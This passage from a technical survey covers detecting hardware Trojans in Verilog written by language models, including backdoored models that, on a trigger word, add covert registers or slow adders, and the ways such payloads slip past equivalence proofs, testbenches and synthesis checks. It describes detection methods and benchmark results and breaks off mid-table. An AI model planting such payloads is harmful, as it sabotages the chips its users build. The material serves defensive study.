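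*Bomberman* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2021) looks for such counters without waiting for them to finish. It defines a time trigger as one that, before it acts, never repeats a value without a reset and never goes through all possible values. The tool starts with a list of suspects containing every register and every group of connected registers. During a simulation, it removes each one that repeats a value or takes all its possible values. It removes the counter from 0 to 9 as soon as that counter returns to 0, while a hidden 40-bit counter stays on the list.

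Wide data registers also stay on the list at first, because random tests rarely give a 128-bit register the same value twice. So the researchers run the same tests again without resetting the circuit. Ordinary data registers then repeat their values, but a time trigger keeps advancing. They planted six kinds of time trigger in each of four open designs, including some with irregular steps and some spread over several registers.

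| Design | Items flagged | Planted triggers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption core | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Serial port (UART) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| RISC-V processor | 19 | 6 | 13 |
| OR1200 processor | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Three of the RISC-V false alarms were timeout and performance counters, which do behave like time triggers. The other false alarms in both processors were registers, or in one case a combination of registers, that never changed during the tests. Because the method raises few false alarms, it is a good follow-up to a failed induction step. Trippel and colleagues argue that it can't miss a trigger that fits their definition, but it isn't meant to find triggers activated by particular data.

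### When no trusted reference exists

A team that already has a trusted circuit may ask a model for a faster version, and the original is then the reference. A reference can also be much simpler than the circuit it checks. For example, a table with 64 rows could serve as the reference for the arbiter's choice of winner.

Without a reference, engineers can use the same solvers for property checking, in which they write rules that the circuit must always obey. The choice of rules matters. The faulty arbiter never grants the resource to two requesters at once, or to one that has not asked for it, so it satisfies both of those rules. It breaks this one:

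```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (!reset && req[turn])
    assert (grant == (4'b0001 << turn));
```

The rule is that a requester must win if it asks on its turn. The solver again finds 1101 with `turn` at 0 or 3. But the rule doesn't cover who wins when that requester is idle, so a fault confined to those cases would pass. It also relies on the generated circuit's own `turn` register, whereas a more careful check would count the turns separately.

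For some circuits, a solver can compare the design with itself. Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*, do this for accelerators whose result depends only on the current input and not on earlier ones, such as many encryption cores. They make two copies of the design, give them the same inputs, and let the solver choose a different starting state for each. One copy may therefore start with its trigger already satisfied while the other's is dormant. The check proceeds as follows:

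1. Find every register and output that the inputs can affect within one cycle, and prove that these have equal values in both copies.
2. Assume that those signals are equal, and prove the same for the signals they can affect one cycle later.
3. Repeat until no new signals appear.
4. List any registers and outputs that the inputs never affect, and inspect them.

The length of the trigger sequence doesn't matter, because the solver never has to work through it. The last step is needed for a timer that runs from reset and drives only its own payload. Duque Antón and colleagues report that their method detected all the sequential Trojans in the accelerators of Trust-Hub, a public collection of benchmark Trojans.

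The method would not work on the arbiter, because two copies with different values of `turn` should grant different requesters. It also can't find a payload triggered only by the current input, such as the one in the adder that fails for one value of `a`. Both copies receive that value and give the same wrong sum. Duque Antón and colleagues leave such triggers to other methods.

If the model that wrote the circuit also writes the reference, and misreads the request the same way both times, the solver will prove that two wrong circuits are equivalent. A backdoored model could also put the same payload in both. Using a different model for the reference should help, though two models trained on the same poisoned repositories might share a backdoor. A short reference that a person has read is safer.

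In VERI-SURE, an agent system, a model first turns each request into a structured specification, from which other agents write the circuit, the tests and any reference logic. Liu and colleagues audited all 209 specifications and found errors in 12 (5.7%), which gives some idea of how often ordinary mistakes enter at this stage. The system still solved nine of those 12 tasks because it could correct the circuit using the benchmark's trusted testbench. An engineer without such a testbench would have no independent evidence that the specification was wrong. For this reason, Liu and colleagues use proofs only as debugging hints, not as grounds for accepting a circuit.

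### Timing, reset and undefined behavior

A miter compares outputs cycle by cycle, so it rejects a correct circuit that answers later than the reference. If the generated circuit always takes two extra cycles, the engineer can delay the reference's output by two cycles and prove

$$y_{\text{new}}(t+2) = y_{\text{ref}}(t)$$

If the delay varies, the engineer can compare results only when both circuits signal that a result is ready. This comparison misses a circuit that stalls forever, because that circuit never signals a result to compare. The engineer therefore has to add a rule that every request gets an answer within some number of cycles.

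The engineer also has to state how reset behaves at the start, because SymbiYosys doesn't treat reset signals specially. Assuming that reset is 1 for one cycle and 0 afterwards is convenient, but the proof then excludes any fault that follows a second reset. For this reason, YosysHQ advises leaving reset unrestricted after the first cycles. Any assumption about the inputs can exclude faults in the same way. If an engineer assumes that a certain command never arrives, the proof won't cover a payload that the command triggers.

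The reference may also leave some behavior undefined. A state machine with three states needs two bits, which have four possible values, and the designer may not specify what happens for the fourth. Yosys can treat an undefined output of the reference as matching anything, which avoids false alarms on correct circuits but also allows the generated circuit to output anything there. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021) describes Trojans that use such gaps as triggers. Its method, which needs no reference, translates the circuit into C++ and runs it on symbolic inputs to find which states the circuit can reach and how it behaves in them. A simpler precaution is to define every case in the reference, for example by sending the unused state back to the starting state.

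### The cost of a proof

A solver may run out of time, especially on multipliers, which are known to be hard. Engineers reduce the work by proving one module at a time, or by comparing internal signals so that each proof covers only a small piece of logic. An unfinished proof doesn't establish whether the designs are equivalent, so reporting it as a pass would be misleading.

When references exist, many equivalence proofs can be run automatically. In *VeriInteresting*, Collini and colleagues evaluated 18 models on VeriThoughts, a benchmark that uses Yosys to check generated code against reference designs. They tried ten prompting methods with each model and made 20 attempts per method, for a total of 3,600 circuits per task. They note that equivalence checking takes more computation than simulation and requires a trusted design, which a person still has to write.

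It is much less clear whether language models make hardware proofs less work. VERI-SURE provides the most direct evidence from 2026. With GPT-5.2, it solved 57 of 67 hard tasks, compared with 49 without its formal checks. In one example, a miter showed that a signed multiplier mishandled the sign bit of one input, allowing a small repair. In a run of the full benchmark, though, the agent that writes miters ran only 30 times, and four of those runs ended without an answer because of timeouts, unsupported code or inconclusive solver results.

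The improvement of eight tasks can't be credited to proofs alone, because the formal checks also include assertions that run in an ordinary simulator. The study doesn't measure the engineers' time or compare its costs with those of proofs that people set up. More importantly for rare triggers, VERI-SURE uses these checks only after a circuit fails compilation or simulation. A circuit with a well-hidden Trojan would pass simulation, so the system would accept it without attempting a proof.

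Language models might also help by writing the extra conditions that make an induction step succeed. A solver would check each condition, so a bad suggestion would waste time without making the proof unsound. The proof would still need a reference to compare against.

### Storage that affects no output

Equivalence checking compares outputs, so it accepts a correct but slow design. It also accepts the covert register that Yang and colleagues trained their models to add. Let $x$ be the circuit's inputs, $s$ its normal state and $c$ the covert register, which holds a copy of some input. The outputs are still

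$$y = f(x, s)$$

and $c$ does not appear in $f$. The solver correctly proves that every output matches the reference, for all inputs and all time. No increase in $k$ would change this. The self-comparison by Duque Antón and colleagues would miss the register too, because it copies the same input in both copies of the design and has no trigger to separate them.

The payload is two lines long. One declares a signal with the attribute `keep`, which tells the synthesis tool not to remove it, and the other copies an input to it. The version printed in the paper doesn't store the input. Verilog's `reg` keyword doesn't by itself create a flip-flop, and the copy has no clock, so the old value is lost when the input changes. The signal is also one bit wide, so it copies only the lowest bit of a wider input. A tool that counts flip-flops would therefore find nothing extra in the printed version, although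 it would count the extra flip-flop in a clocked version.

Comparing structures instead of outputs can expose either version. The engineer matches the signals in the generated circuit with those in the reference and examines any that remain unmatched. This works well if the model was asked to make a small change to an existing design, but poorly for code written from scratch, since two legitimate designs can store the same information differently. For example, a machine with four states may use either two or four flip-flops.

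Tracing backward from the outputs is more reliable and needs no reference. The tool marks every signal that feeds an output, then every signal that feeds those, and continues through the registers until it finds nothing new. In the counter from 0 to 9, `last` leads to `count`, and `count` leads to `reset` and back to itself. An added copy of `count` would remain unmarked. Synthesis tools normally delete such logic, which is why the payload needs the `keep` attribute. An engineer can therefore remove `keep` from a copy of the code, synthesize it again, and see which logic disappears.

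That second netlist may be the better one to build, since the covert signal is gone and an equivalence check can confirm that the outputs haven't changed. Engineers also use `keep` for legitimate purposes such as debugging signals, so they would need to review the list of deleted logic. The trace would miss a register connected to an output, even if the connection never changes the result.

Information-flow analysis follows the data instead. The engineer labels a secret input, such as an encryption key, and the tool adds a parallel circuit that tracks where the label can spread. Yosys's `glift` command offers several rules for each gate. For an AND gate with inputs $a$ and $b$ and labels $a_t$ and $b_t$, the precise rule for the output's label is

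$$y_t = (a \land b_t) \lor (b \land a_t) \lor (a_t \land b_t)$$

If $a$ is an unlabeled 0 and $b$ is secret, the output is 0 whatever $b$ is, so it reveals nothing about $b$ and gets no label. The rule $y_t = a_t \lor b_t$ needs less logic, but it labels the output anyway and so raises more false alarms.

A solver can then check whether the label ever reaches a forbidden place. The usual rule, that a secret must not reach a public output, would miss the covert register because the copy never reaches an output. To catch it, the engineer needs a stricter rule that lists every signal allowed to carry the secret, which would flag the register because it isn't on the list. Such a list is short for a small module but laborious to write for a processor. The rules also need exceptions, since the ciphertext in an encryption core has to depend on the key. Even a complete analysis of this kind shows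 only that the circuit copies the key, not that anyone could read the copy.

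## Measuring performance regressions in circuits with correct outputs

An equivalence proof would accept RTL-Breaker's slow adder, because its sums are correct. To find this kind of regression, an engineer has to synthesize the circuit, measure it and compare the result with a baseline. The measurement is routine, but the comparison is difficult because synthesis tools can remove or exaggerate the difference between two pieces of code, and even models that no one has tampered with often write inefficient circuits.

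### Defining a regression

To say that a circuit has regressed, an engineer has to choose a metric, a baseline, the tool settings and a threshold. If $M$ is a metric where lower is better, such as delay, and $\theta$ is the threshold, the circuit has regressed when

$$\frac{M_{\text{generated}}}{M_{\text{baseline}}} > 1 + \theta$$

With $\theta = 0.1$, this flags any circuit that is more than 10% worse than the baseline. Both measurements have to use the same tool, options, gate library and target clock period. The threshold also has to exceed the tools' noise, because many place-and-route programs start from a random arrangement, and the same netlist can come out a few percent faster or slower on a second run.

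Area is the easiest metric to measure. The tool adds up the gates or, for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), counts the lookup tables, small memories used in place of gates. Power is harder to measure because much of it depends on how often signals change. *CktEvo* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves power out of its optimization goals partly because it depends on the workload. A fair power comparison runs both circuits on the same inputs and compares energy per result, because a circuit that draws less power but takes twice as long may save no energy.

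### Clock delay, latency and throughput

Three common measures of a circuit's speed are clock delay, latency and throughput, and one circuit can be faster than another by one measure but slower by a different one. Clock delay sets the shortest clock period. Latency is the time from a request to its result, or the number of cycles multiplied by the clock period. Throughput is the number of results per second.

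A division circuit in *FinHardBench* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far correctness and performance can diverge. The benchmark tests models on 33 circuits for financial trading, one of which computes an average price and has to divide 48-bit numbers. The reference design computes one binary digit per cycle and takes 48 cycles. GPT-5.4 instead used Verilog's `/` operator, which requires the whole division to finish within one cycle. The synthesis tool turned this into a chain of more than 100 levels of logic.

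The table uses the clock rates that Fu and colleagues measured on two FPGAs. The times are based on the assumption that the reference needs about 50 cycles per division, including the start and finish.

| Measure | Reference, Lattice ECP5 | `/` version, Lattice ECP5 | Reference, Kintex UltraScale+ | `/` version, Kintex UltraScale+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest clock rate | 216 MHz | 2.95 MHz | 981 MHz | 22.1 MHz |
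| Cycles per result | About 50 | 1 | About 50 | 1 |
| Time per result | 232 ns | 339 ns | 51 ns | 45 ns |

By clock rate, the `/` version is 73 times worse on the first chip and 44 times worse on the second. By latency, it is about 1.5 times worse on the first and slightly better on the second. The clock rate still matters most if other circuits share the clock, because they all have to slow down too. (The paper's case study gives the reference a clock rate of 46.5 MHz, but its tables list that figure for a different circuit, and 216 MHz fits the measured delay much better.)

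Each circuit here finishes one division before starting the next, so latency also determines throughput. A pipelined divider with the same latency could start a new division every cycle while earlier ones were still in progress, which would give it 50 times the throughput. An engineer who measured only latency would miss a change from the pipelined design to the one-at-a-time design.

A slow module may also cost the whole chip nothing. For a trading system with six stages, Fu and colleagues calculate latency as

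$$L = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{\min_i F_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of cycles in stage $i$ and $F_i$ is its highest clock rate. Their best configuration takes 107.5 ns, which is five cycles at 46.5 MHz. The stage that keeps the list of orders sets this clock rate, since it needs 21.5 ns per cycle. The message decoder needs only 1.4 ns, so it could become ten times slower without affecting the system. But if the order list became 10% slower, so would everything else.

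### The slow adder

In RTL-Breaker, a slow ripple-carry adder replaces a fast carry look-ahead adder. A ripple-carry adder works like addition on paper, with each column waiting for the carry from the column before. A look-ahead adder first computes whether each column would create a carry and whether it would pass one along. It then combines this information in groups, so no column has to wait for all the earlier ones.

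A simple model can estimate the difference. Suppose every AND, OR or XOR gate has at most four inputs and takes one unit of time, and wires take none. In the ripple-carry adder, the first column's carry takes one gate and each further column adds two. The final carry of an $n$-bit adder is therefore ready after

$$T_{\text{ripple}} = 2n - 1$$

units. For a 64-bit look-ahead adder that works in groups of four, the steps are:

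1. Work out for each column whether it creates or passes a carry (1 unit).
2. Combine these signals for groups of 4 columns, then for groups of 16 (4 units).
3. Compute the carries into each group of 16, then into each group of 4, then into each column (6 units).
4. Compute the bits of the sum (1 unit).

This takes 12 units in total. For widths that are powers of four, the general formula is $T_{\text{look-ahead}} = 4\log_4 n$.

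| Width | Ripple-carry | Look-ahead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 7 units | 4 units | 1.8 |
| 16 bits | 31 units | 8 units | 3.9 |
| 64 bits | 127 units | 12 units | 10.6 |

The real gap is probably smaller, because gates with four inputs are slower than gates with two and the look-ahead adder needs longer wires. RTL-Breaker's example is a 4-bit adder, for which the model predicts a loss of three gate delays. A path that short would rarely set a chip's clock rate, but the same substitution in a 64-bit adder could easily create one that does.

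Mankali and colleagues report no delay, area or power for either adder, so their experiment shows that the code changed but doesn't measure any slowdown. Ripple-carry adders are also usually smaller, especially at large widths, so the change isn't a loss by every metric.

### Whether the loss survives synthesis

A synthesis tool may use any gates that produce the right outputs. If the code contains only `a + b`, the tool selects the type of adder, usually according to the target clock period. The backdoored model instead writes the ripple-carry adder as a chain of one-bit adder modules. A strong tool can merge these modules and rearrange their logic into a faster circuit, but a weaker tool, or one configured to preserve module boundaries, will leave the chain as it is.

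The engineer can test this by synthesizing the generated adder and a plain `a + b` with the same settings and a demanding clock target. If the two are equally fast, the synthesis tool has removed the slowdown.

In *A New Benchmark for the Appropriate Evaluation of RTL Code Optimization*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine how often a tool does this. They argue that weak tools exaggerate superficial differences in code. To test this, they took 43 pairs of designs from an earlier collection, RTLRewriter, each with an inefficient version and one that a person had optimized. They synthesized every pair with Yosys and with Design Compiler, a commercial tool from Synopsys, for which they set a clock target of 1 ns.

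| Tool | Optimized version better | No difference | Better in some ways, worse in others | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yosys | 24 | 13 | – | 6 |
| Design Compiler, standard setting | 16 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Design Compiler, strongest setting | 13 | 21 | 1 | 8 |

In one pair, the inefficient version adds 0 to a number and multiplies it by 1 before using it. Few engineers would write this, and a good tool removes it. But the comparison between Yosys and Design Compiler somewhat overstates the effect of the tool, because the researchers used different measures for each. They compared only the number of cells (gates and flip-flops) for Yosys, but also compared power and timing for Design Compiler, which makes it harder for one version to be clearly better.

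Lu and colleagues then wrote 36 pairs of their own for a benchmark called RTL-OPT, with differences meant to survive strong synthesis. In one, the optimized version looks up the value of `10 + sel*3` in a table instead of calculating it, reducing the area from 56.4 to 49.7 µm². According to the paper's summary, the optimized version was better in 35 pairs under the strongest setting and in 33 under Yosys, and never worse under either. The detailed results are less uniform, with one multiplier pair giving identical results under the strongest setting and Yosys needing 104 cells for the optimized 16-bit comparator but only 64 for the original. Nearly three-quarters of the average area saving comes from a single 32-bit divider, so ratios for individual designs are more informative than the average.

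These tests would often miss a slow adder because the tool reports the amount by which the slowest path misses the clock target, or zero if every path meets it. With a target of 1 ns, both versions scored zero in 30 of the 36 pairs. One of these 30 pairs is an adder (of unstated type). With an extremely demanding target of 0.1 ns and the standard setting, its versions missed by 0.57 and 0.46 ns, so their slowest paths took roughly 0.67 and 0.56 ns. The 1 ns target had hidden this difference of about 20%. An engineer looking for a slowdown should tighten the target until at least one version fails, or find the shortest clock period that each version can meet.

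Better tools don't always shrink the gap. Fu and colleagues compared 11 designs on the two FPGAs, using open-source tools for the Lattice chip and AMD's commercial Vivado for the Kintex. The designs ranked almost the same by speed on both chips, with a rank correlation of 0.982. From the Lattice to the Kintex, the gap for the average-price circuit shrank from 73 times to 44, but for a circuit that computes the relative strength index, another trading indicator, the gap between the reference and a version by Claude Sonnet 4.6 grew from 2.7 times to 5.4. Because the chip changed along with the tool, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of synthesis.

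The two sets of results are compatible. Synthesis can remove redundant arithmetic within one clock cycle, but it normally can't spread a one-cycle division over 48 cycles, because that would change when the result appears. A synthesis tool can also replace the ripple-carry adder, but whether it does depends on the tool and its settings.

### Benchmarks that measure efficiency

Several benchmarks now measure generated circuits after synthesis. *ResBench* (Guo and Zhao, 2025) counts the lookup tables used by model-written circuits for FPGA problems in 12 categories. For some problems, simplifying the formula saves hardware. For example, one problem asks for $(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2$, which equals $4ab$. A circuit that computes $4ab$ needs only one multiplication, since multiplying by 4 just shifts the bits, while a circuit that follows the formula as written computes two squares. Both circuits are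 correct, but their lookup table counts differ.

ResBench compares models with one another and doesn't define a best solution for each task. TuRTLe, another benchmark, checks correctness, synthesis, area, delay and power, but relies on reference designs from VerilogEval. *Pluto* (Abdelatty, Nouh and colleagues, 2025) criticizes both approaches because neither shows how good a circuit could have been.

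Pluto has 114 problems, each with three references that engineers optimized separately for area, delay and power. In one problem, the circuit counts the zeros at the end of a 32-bit number. Compared with a simple version, the area reference reduces area by 33%, the delay reference reduces delay by 44%, and the power reference reduces power by 34%, but each does worse than the others on the metrics it wasn't designed for. A circuit that is slower than the delay reference may therefore still be well optimized for area.

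The benchmark scores each correct circuit on a scale that runs from an upper limit $T$ to the best reference value $R$. If the circuit's measured value is $\hat R$, its score is

$$e = \frac{\max(0,\; T - \hat R)}{T - R}$$

and an incorrect circuit scores zero. Suppose the reference has a delay of 10 ns and the limit is 20 ns. A circuit with a delay of 12 ns then scores 0.8. With a limit of 110 ns, the same circuit would score 0.98, so scores are hard to interpret without knowing the limit. The average score for a single attempt is called eff@1.

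Abdelatty and colleagues tested 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table shows the model with the highest pass@1 for each of the two tasks.

| Task | Model | Pass@1 | Eff@1, area | Eff@1, delay | Eff@1, power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve existing Verilog | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 78.3% | 63.8% | 65.9% | 64.0% |
| Write Verilog from a description | DeepSeek-Chat | 55.7% | 54.5% | 55.2% | 52.8% |

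The efficiency scores look low mainly because they count incorrect circuits as zero. Dividing eff@1 by pass@1 gives the average for correct circuits alone, which is 81–84% in the first row and 95–99% in the second. When DeepSeek-Chat wrote a correct circuit from a description, it was usually close to the expert reference on this scale. With ten attempts, its area score (72.6%) exceeded its pass rate (71.9%), so some circuits must have scored above 1, which means they beat the reference.

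Pluto also gives some evidence that the choice of synthesis tool does not decide the outcome. Abdelatty and colleagues synthesized their references with both Yosys and Cadence's commercial tool Genus, using two chip technologies, and found similar efficiency scores each time. Their references deliberately change the design's structure, while many of the RTLRewriter pairs differ in ways that a tool can easily undo.

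Efficiency scores need reliable correctness tests, because a circuit can save gates by leaving out rare cases. The paper says its testbenches cover all inputs, but the one it prints for the zero-counting circuit tries only 200 random 32-bit values. A circuit that gave wrong answers only for nonzero values ending in at least 16 zero bits would have a 99.7% chance of passing. The circuit would get a higher area score if leaving out those cases made it smaller.

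Fu and colleagues' benchmark adds measurements after place and route, when wire delays are known. They gave six models three attempts at each of the 33 tasks. For 11 tasks, they compare the delay of the slowest path in the correct circuits with that of the reference. In six of these tasks, the models' circuits were at most 17% slower, and in two of the six they were slightly faster. The largest slowdowns were in tasks that involve division, where the slowest path took 3.6 times as long as the reference for the relative strength index and 13.7 times as long for the average price.

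Those two ratios come from only three correct circuits, one that computed the relative strength index and two that computed the average price. One of the average-price circuits had a path of 5.07 ns, slightly shorter than the reference's 5.3 ns. The other's path must have been about 140 ns for the two to average the reported 72.7 ns. The ratio of 13.7 therefore combines one circuit that was no slower than the reference with another whose path was about 26 times as long. The `/` version by GPT-5.4 described above had a path of 307.7 ns, which matches neither circuit, so it probably gave wrong outputs.

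Measurements of incorrect circuits can be misleading. In 206 of the 594 attempts, the tools built a circuit that then failed simulation, and nothing in the timing report revealed the error. The paper's averages for clock rate and size include these circuits. MiniMax M2.7 has the highest average clock rate (231 MHz) and uses the fewest lookup tables, but only 19% of its attempts were correct. GPT-5.4 averages 141 MHz, and 61% of its attempts were correct. If a model fails the hard tasks, its averages come mostly from small, simple circuits.

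### Slowdowns on rare inputs

Synthesis reports can show that a circuit is always slow, but not that it occasionally delays its output. Suppose a divider normally raises `valid` 49 cycles after it receives `start`, but takes another 1,000 cycles for one particular 32-bit divisor and still gives the correct answer. Checking for that divisor takes about 11 four-input lookup tables. GPT-5.4's circuits use 1,573 on average, so the extra logic would be too small to distinguish from normal variation in circuit size.

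Many testbenches would also accept this divider:

```verilog
start = 1;
@(posedge clk);
start = 0;
wait (valid);
if (quotient !== expected) errors = errors + 1;
```

This test waits for as long as the circuit needs and then checks the result, so the circuit passes even if the test tries the triggering divisor. Tolerating different latencies is useful because a faster design may need more cycles. Pluto's testbenches for circuits with memory work this way to accept pipelined designs. But the same tolerance hides a stall unless the test also limits the number of cycles.

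*SENTAUR* (2024) lists performance degradation as a possible effect of a triggered Trojan. In its example, the output repeatedly drops to 0 for a short time. A testbench that compares outputs on every cycle would detect this, but one that reads the output only when `valid` is high might not.

A counter can enforce a limit. Here `waited` is 0 when the divider is idle, and the divider takes a new request only after the cycle in which it raises `valid`:

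```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset || valid)            waited <= 0;
  else if (start || waited != 0) waited <= waited + 1;

always @(posedge clk)
  if (!reset) assert (waited <= 50);
```

In simulation, this catches the stall only if a test uses the triggering divisor. A solver can use the same assertion to check every divisor. The rule is then a bounded-response property, which requires an answer within a fixed number of cycles:

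$$\text{start}(t) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(t+1) \lor \text{valid}(t+2) \lor \dots \lor \text{valid}(t+50)$$

The solver can find the triggering divisor by itself, but a bounded check has to cover more than 50 cycles. Proving the timing bound is often much easier than proving the quotient correct, because it needs only the logic that decides when `valid` rises.

The limit should be close to the normal latency, since a limit of 2,000 cycles would miss the stalled divider. The engineer needs a separate rule for throughput, because a circuit could answer each request on time and then take no new ones for a thousand cycles. Some waiting is legitimate, such as when a queue is full or a memory has not yet replied. The counter should pause during these periods, but only in response to signals from outside the circuit, because a generated circuit that could signal that it was blocked could pause the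 counter during its own stall.

If a circuit's latency should not depend on its data, a solver can check this by comparing two copies of the circuit. Both copies start from reset and receive requests on the same cycles but with different operands, and their `valid` signals must always match. The solver can expose a slowdown by giving one copy the triggering divisor and the other an ordinary one. This check needs no reference design or latency limit, but it misses circuits that are slow for every input or that stall at a fixed time after reset, because both copies would behave alike.

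Processors are harder to check because their timing varies even when they work correctly. The same load instruction may take a few cycles if the data is in a nearby cache and hundreds if it has to come from memory. A software model that predicts only the results of instructions can't be used to check their timing. Engineers can look for performance bugs by running the same programs on the processor and on an earlier version of it, or on a model that also predicts timing, and comparing the cycle counts.

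Measuring total running time is a poor way to find a rare stall. If a program runs for a billion cycles and stalls once for 1,000 cycles, its running time grows by one part in a million. Recording the longest time for each type of instruction can reveal such a stall, provided the engineer also records cache misses and other ordinary causes of delay. The program still has to trigger the stall, so the methods for reaching rare logic remain useful. An attacker who can trigger the stall repeatedly could cause a denial of service.

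### Inefficient code without tampering

Poor measured performance is weak evidence of a backdoor. The models that Fu and colleagues tested are not known to have been poisoned, yet most of the average-price circuits those models wrote used the slow one-cycle division. The researchers attribute this to the lack of efficient dividers in public Verilog. Abdelatty and colleagues point to a more general cause, the lack of efficiency labels on training examples. Without feedback from synthesis, a model gets no signal about whether a change shortens the slowest path. Ordinary inefficiency can therefore cause losses at least as large as the gate model predicts for a 64-bit ripple-carry adder.

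Reference designs are an unreliable baseline for detecting tampering because their quality varies. Pluto's engineers improved RTLLM's reference designs by an average of 19% in area, 23% in delay and 20% in power, and VerilogEval's by 10–14% on each metric. In *Alpha-RTL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model separately on each RTLLM task while it searched for better circuits, using synthesis results as feedback. Its best circuits reduced the product of area, delay and power by 65%, which would correspond to about 30% on each metric if the savings were equal. However, some tasks had a reported delay of zero, so their product reflected only the other metrics. Correctness also depended on the benchmark's testbenches.

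Formally verified edits to larger projects support the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues let language models edit 11 established open-source designs and kept an edit only if a formal check found the new version equivalent. DeepSeek-V3's edits cut the delay of a hardware security module from 11.6 to 7.6 ns but barely changed that of an Ethernet controller. A rule that flagged every circuit at least 30% slower than the best known version would therefore flag the original security module.

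The better baseline for testing whether a prompt trigger causes a slowdown is the same model's range of results on matched prompts, which ask for the same circuit without the suspected trigger. Suppose a model writes ripple-carry adders for 30% of ordinary requests, and a backdoor would raise this to 90% when the trigger is present. If a prompt with the trigger produces a ripple-carry adder, that result is only three times as likely with the backdoor as without it. If backdoors are rare, one such result is far from enough to conclude that the model has one.

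Repeated attempts are much more informative than a single attempt. If the model writes 6 ripple-carry adders in response to 20 ordinary requests and 18 in response to 20 requests containing the suspected word, chance would produce a difference this large in that direction only about once in 8,000 comparisons. An engineer who tries hundreds of words would need stronger evidence for each, since some words would stand out by luck. Every circuit has to pass the same correctness check. The engineer should compare the full range of delays as well as the averages, because a backdoor that acts in a tenth of attempts could leave the typical circuit unchanged.

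RTL-Breaker's adder example illustrates the intended attack but doesn't establish that the trigger word caused the model to write a ripple-carry adder. The two printed requests differ in several words besides the trigger, and the paper shows only one circuit for each. It doesn't report how often either model writes a ripple-carry adder in response to either request.

Even a reliable difference may have an innocent explanation. For example, a request for a "small" adder should produce more ripple-carry designs than a request for a "fast" one. The difference suggests a backdoor only if the suspected word is irrelevant to the circuit, or if the slower version has no area or power benefit that a user could have been requesting with that word.

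Matched prompts also fail if the model writes slow circuits regardless of the request. A supplier could train a model to do this deliberately, or a developer could cause it accidentally by training on poor examples. Comparing the model's circuits with those from other models would show that they are slow, but not why. An engineer who only needs a good circuit can reject one that misses its speed target without knowing the cause.

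## Detectors that read the code

Unlike the methods described so far, some detectors only read the code and estimate, usually within seconds, whether it contains a Trojan. They need no testbench or reference design. Most learn from labeled examples and work best on Trojans that resemble those examples. FANCI also works without tests, but it applies a fixed formula to each wire instead of learning from examples.

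### Turning code into a graph

GNN4TJ, published in 2021, was an early detector of this kind. According to *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022), it converts the Verilog into a data-flow graph, which shows which values each signal depends on, and a small neural network then labels the whole design. For the adder that gives a wrong sum for one value of `a`, the graph contains roughly these links:

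```
sum    -> choose(match, 0, normal)
match  -> equals(a, 40321)
normal -> plus(a, b)
```

Every signal, constant and operation is a node. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (Yasaei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an extended version of the method that gives each node a list of 300 numbers, all zero except for a 1 that marks its type. There are 28 types of operation. Signals with familiar names such as `clk` get their own types, and unfamiliar names share a general one. All constants have the same type, whatever their value.

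The network then updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbors:

$$X^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat D^{-1/2}\,\hat A\,\hat D^{-1/2}\,X^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Each row of $X^{(l)}$ describes one node after $l$ updates. $\hat A$ records which nodes are connected, counting each node as its own neighbor, and $\hat D$ scales the result by the number of connections. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights the network learns in training, and $\sigma$ typically replaces negative numbers with zero. After two updates, the row for `match` reflects the comparison, the constant and the choice that `match` controls.

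The network then scores the nodes and keeps the top 80%. It takes the largest value in each column to get one list of 200 numbers for the whole design, and a final layer turns this list into a probability that the design contains a Trojan.

The counter from 0 to 9 shows why false alarms are hard to avoid. Like the faulty adder, it compares a signal with a constant and uses the result to choose between zero and a sum. The graph doesn't distinguish 9 from 40321, so the network has to rely on the surrounding circuit to tell the two designs apart.

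Yasaei and colleagues started with 34 Trojans in three circuits from Trust-Hub, the public benchmark collection. They added standalone copies of the Trojans, put some into two more circuits and collected extra clean designs, which gave them 85 samples with Trojans and 47 without. They trained the network repeatedly, each time leaving out one circuit to test on. It found 97% of the Trojans in Verilog and took 21 milliseconds per design. A separate network found 84% of the Trojans in netlists.

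Leaving a circuit out of training ensures that the network hasn't seen that circuit's normal logic. But the same Trojan may still appear in the training data, inside another circuit or on its own, and the researchers don't describe removing such copies. The 97% may therefore overstate how well the method finds new Trojans.

### TrojanLoC

In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) represent the code's text with a language model instead of using a graph. They argue that graphs lose some of the code's meaning and that networks with only a few layers cover too little of the circuit around each node.

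The researchers started with about 4,000 clean modules from VeriGen's collection. GPT-4.1 wrote four Trojan versions of each module, one for each type of effect: changed function, leaked information, denial of service and worse performance. The finished dataset has more than 17,000 Trojan designs, about 80% of the total. They removed comments and variable names that revealed the Trojans, then used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing.

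The detector works as follows:

1. A language model fine-tuned on hardware code converts each piece of text in the module (a token) into a list of numbers.
2. The detector averages these lists to get one list for the module, and a small neural network compresses it to 128 numbers.
3. A set of decision trees uses the compressed list to label the module clean or Trojan. Another set predicts the type of Trojan.
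4. To find the harmful lines, the detector represents each line in a similar way, combines it with its neighbors and, in some versions, the whole module, and classifies it.

The researchers report precision (the share of flagged modules that contain Trojans) and recall (the share of Trojan modules that the detector flags). The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

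The table also includes a simple rule for comparison, which labels every module a Trojan.

| Method | Accuracy | Recall, Trojan | F1, Trojan | F1, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN4TJ (graph of the Verilog) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| TrojanSAINT (graph of the netlist) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
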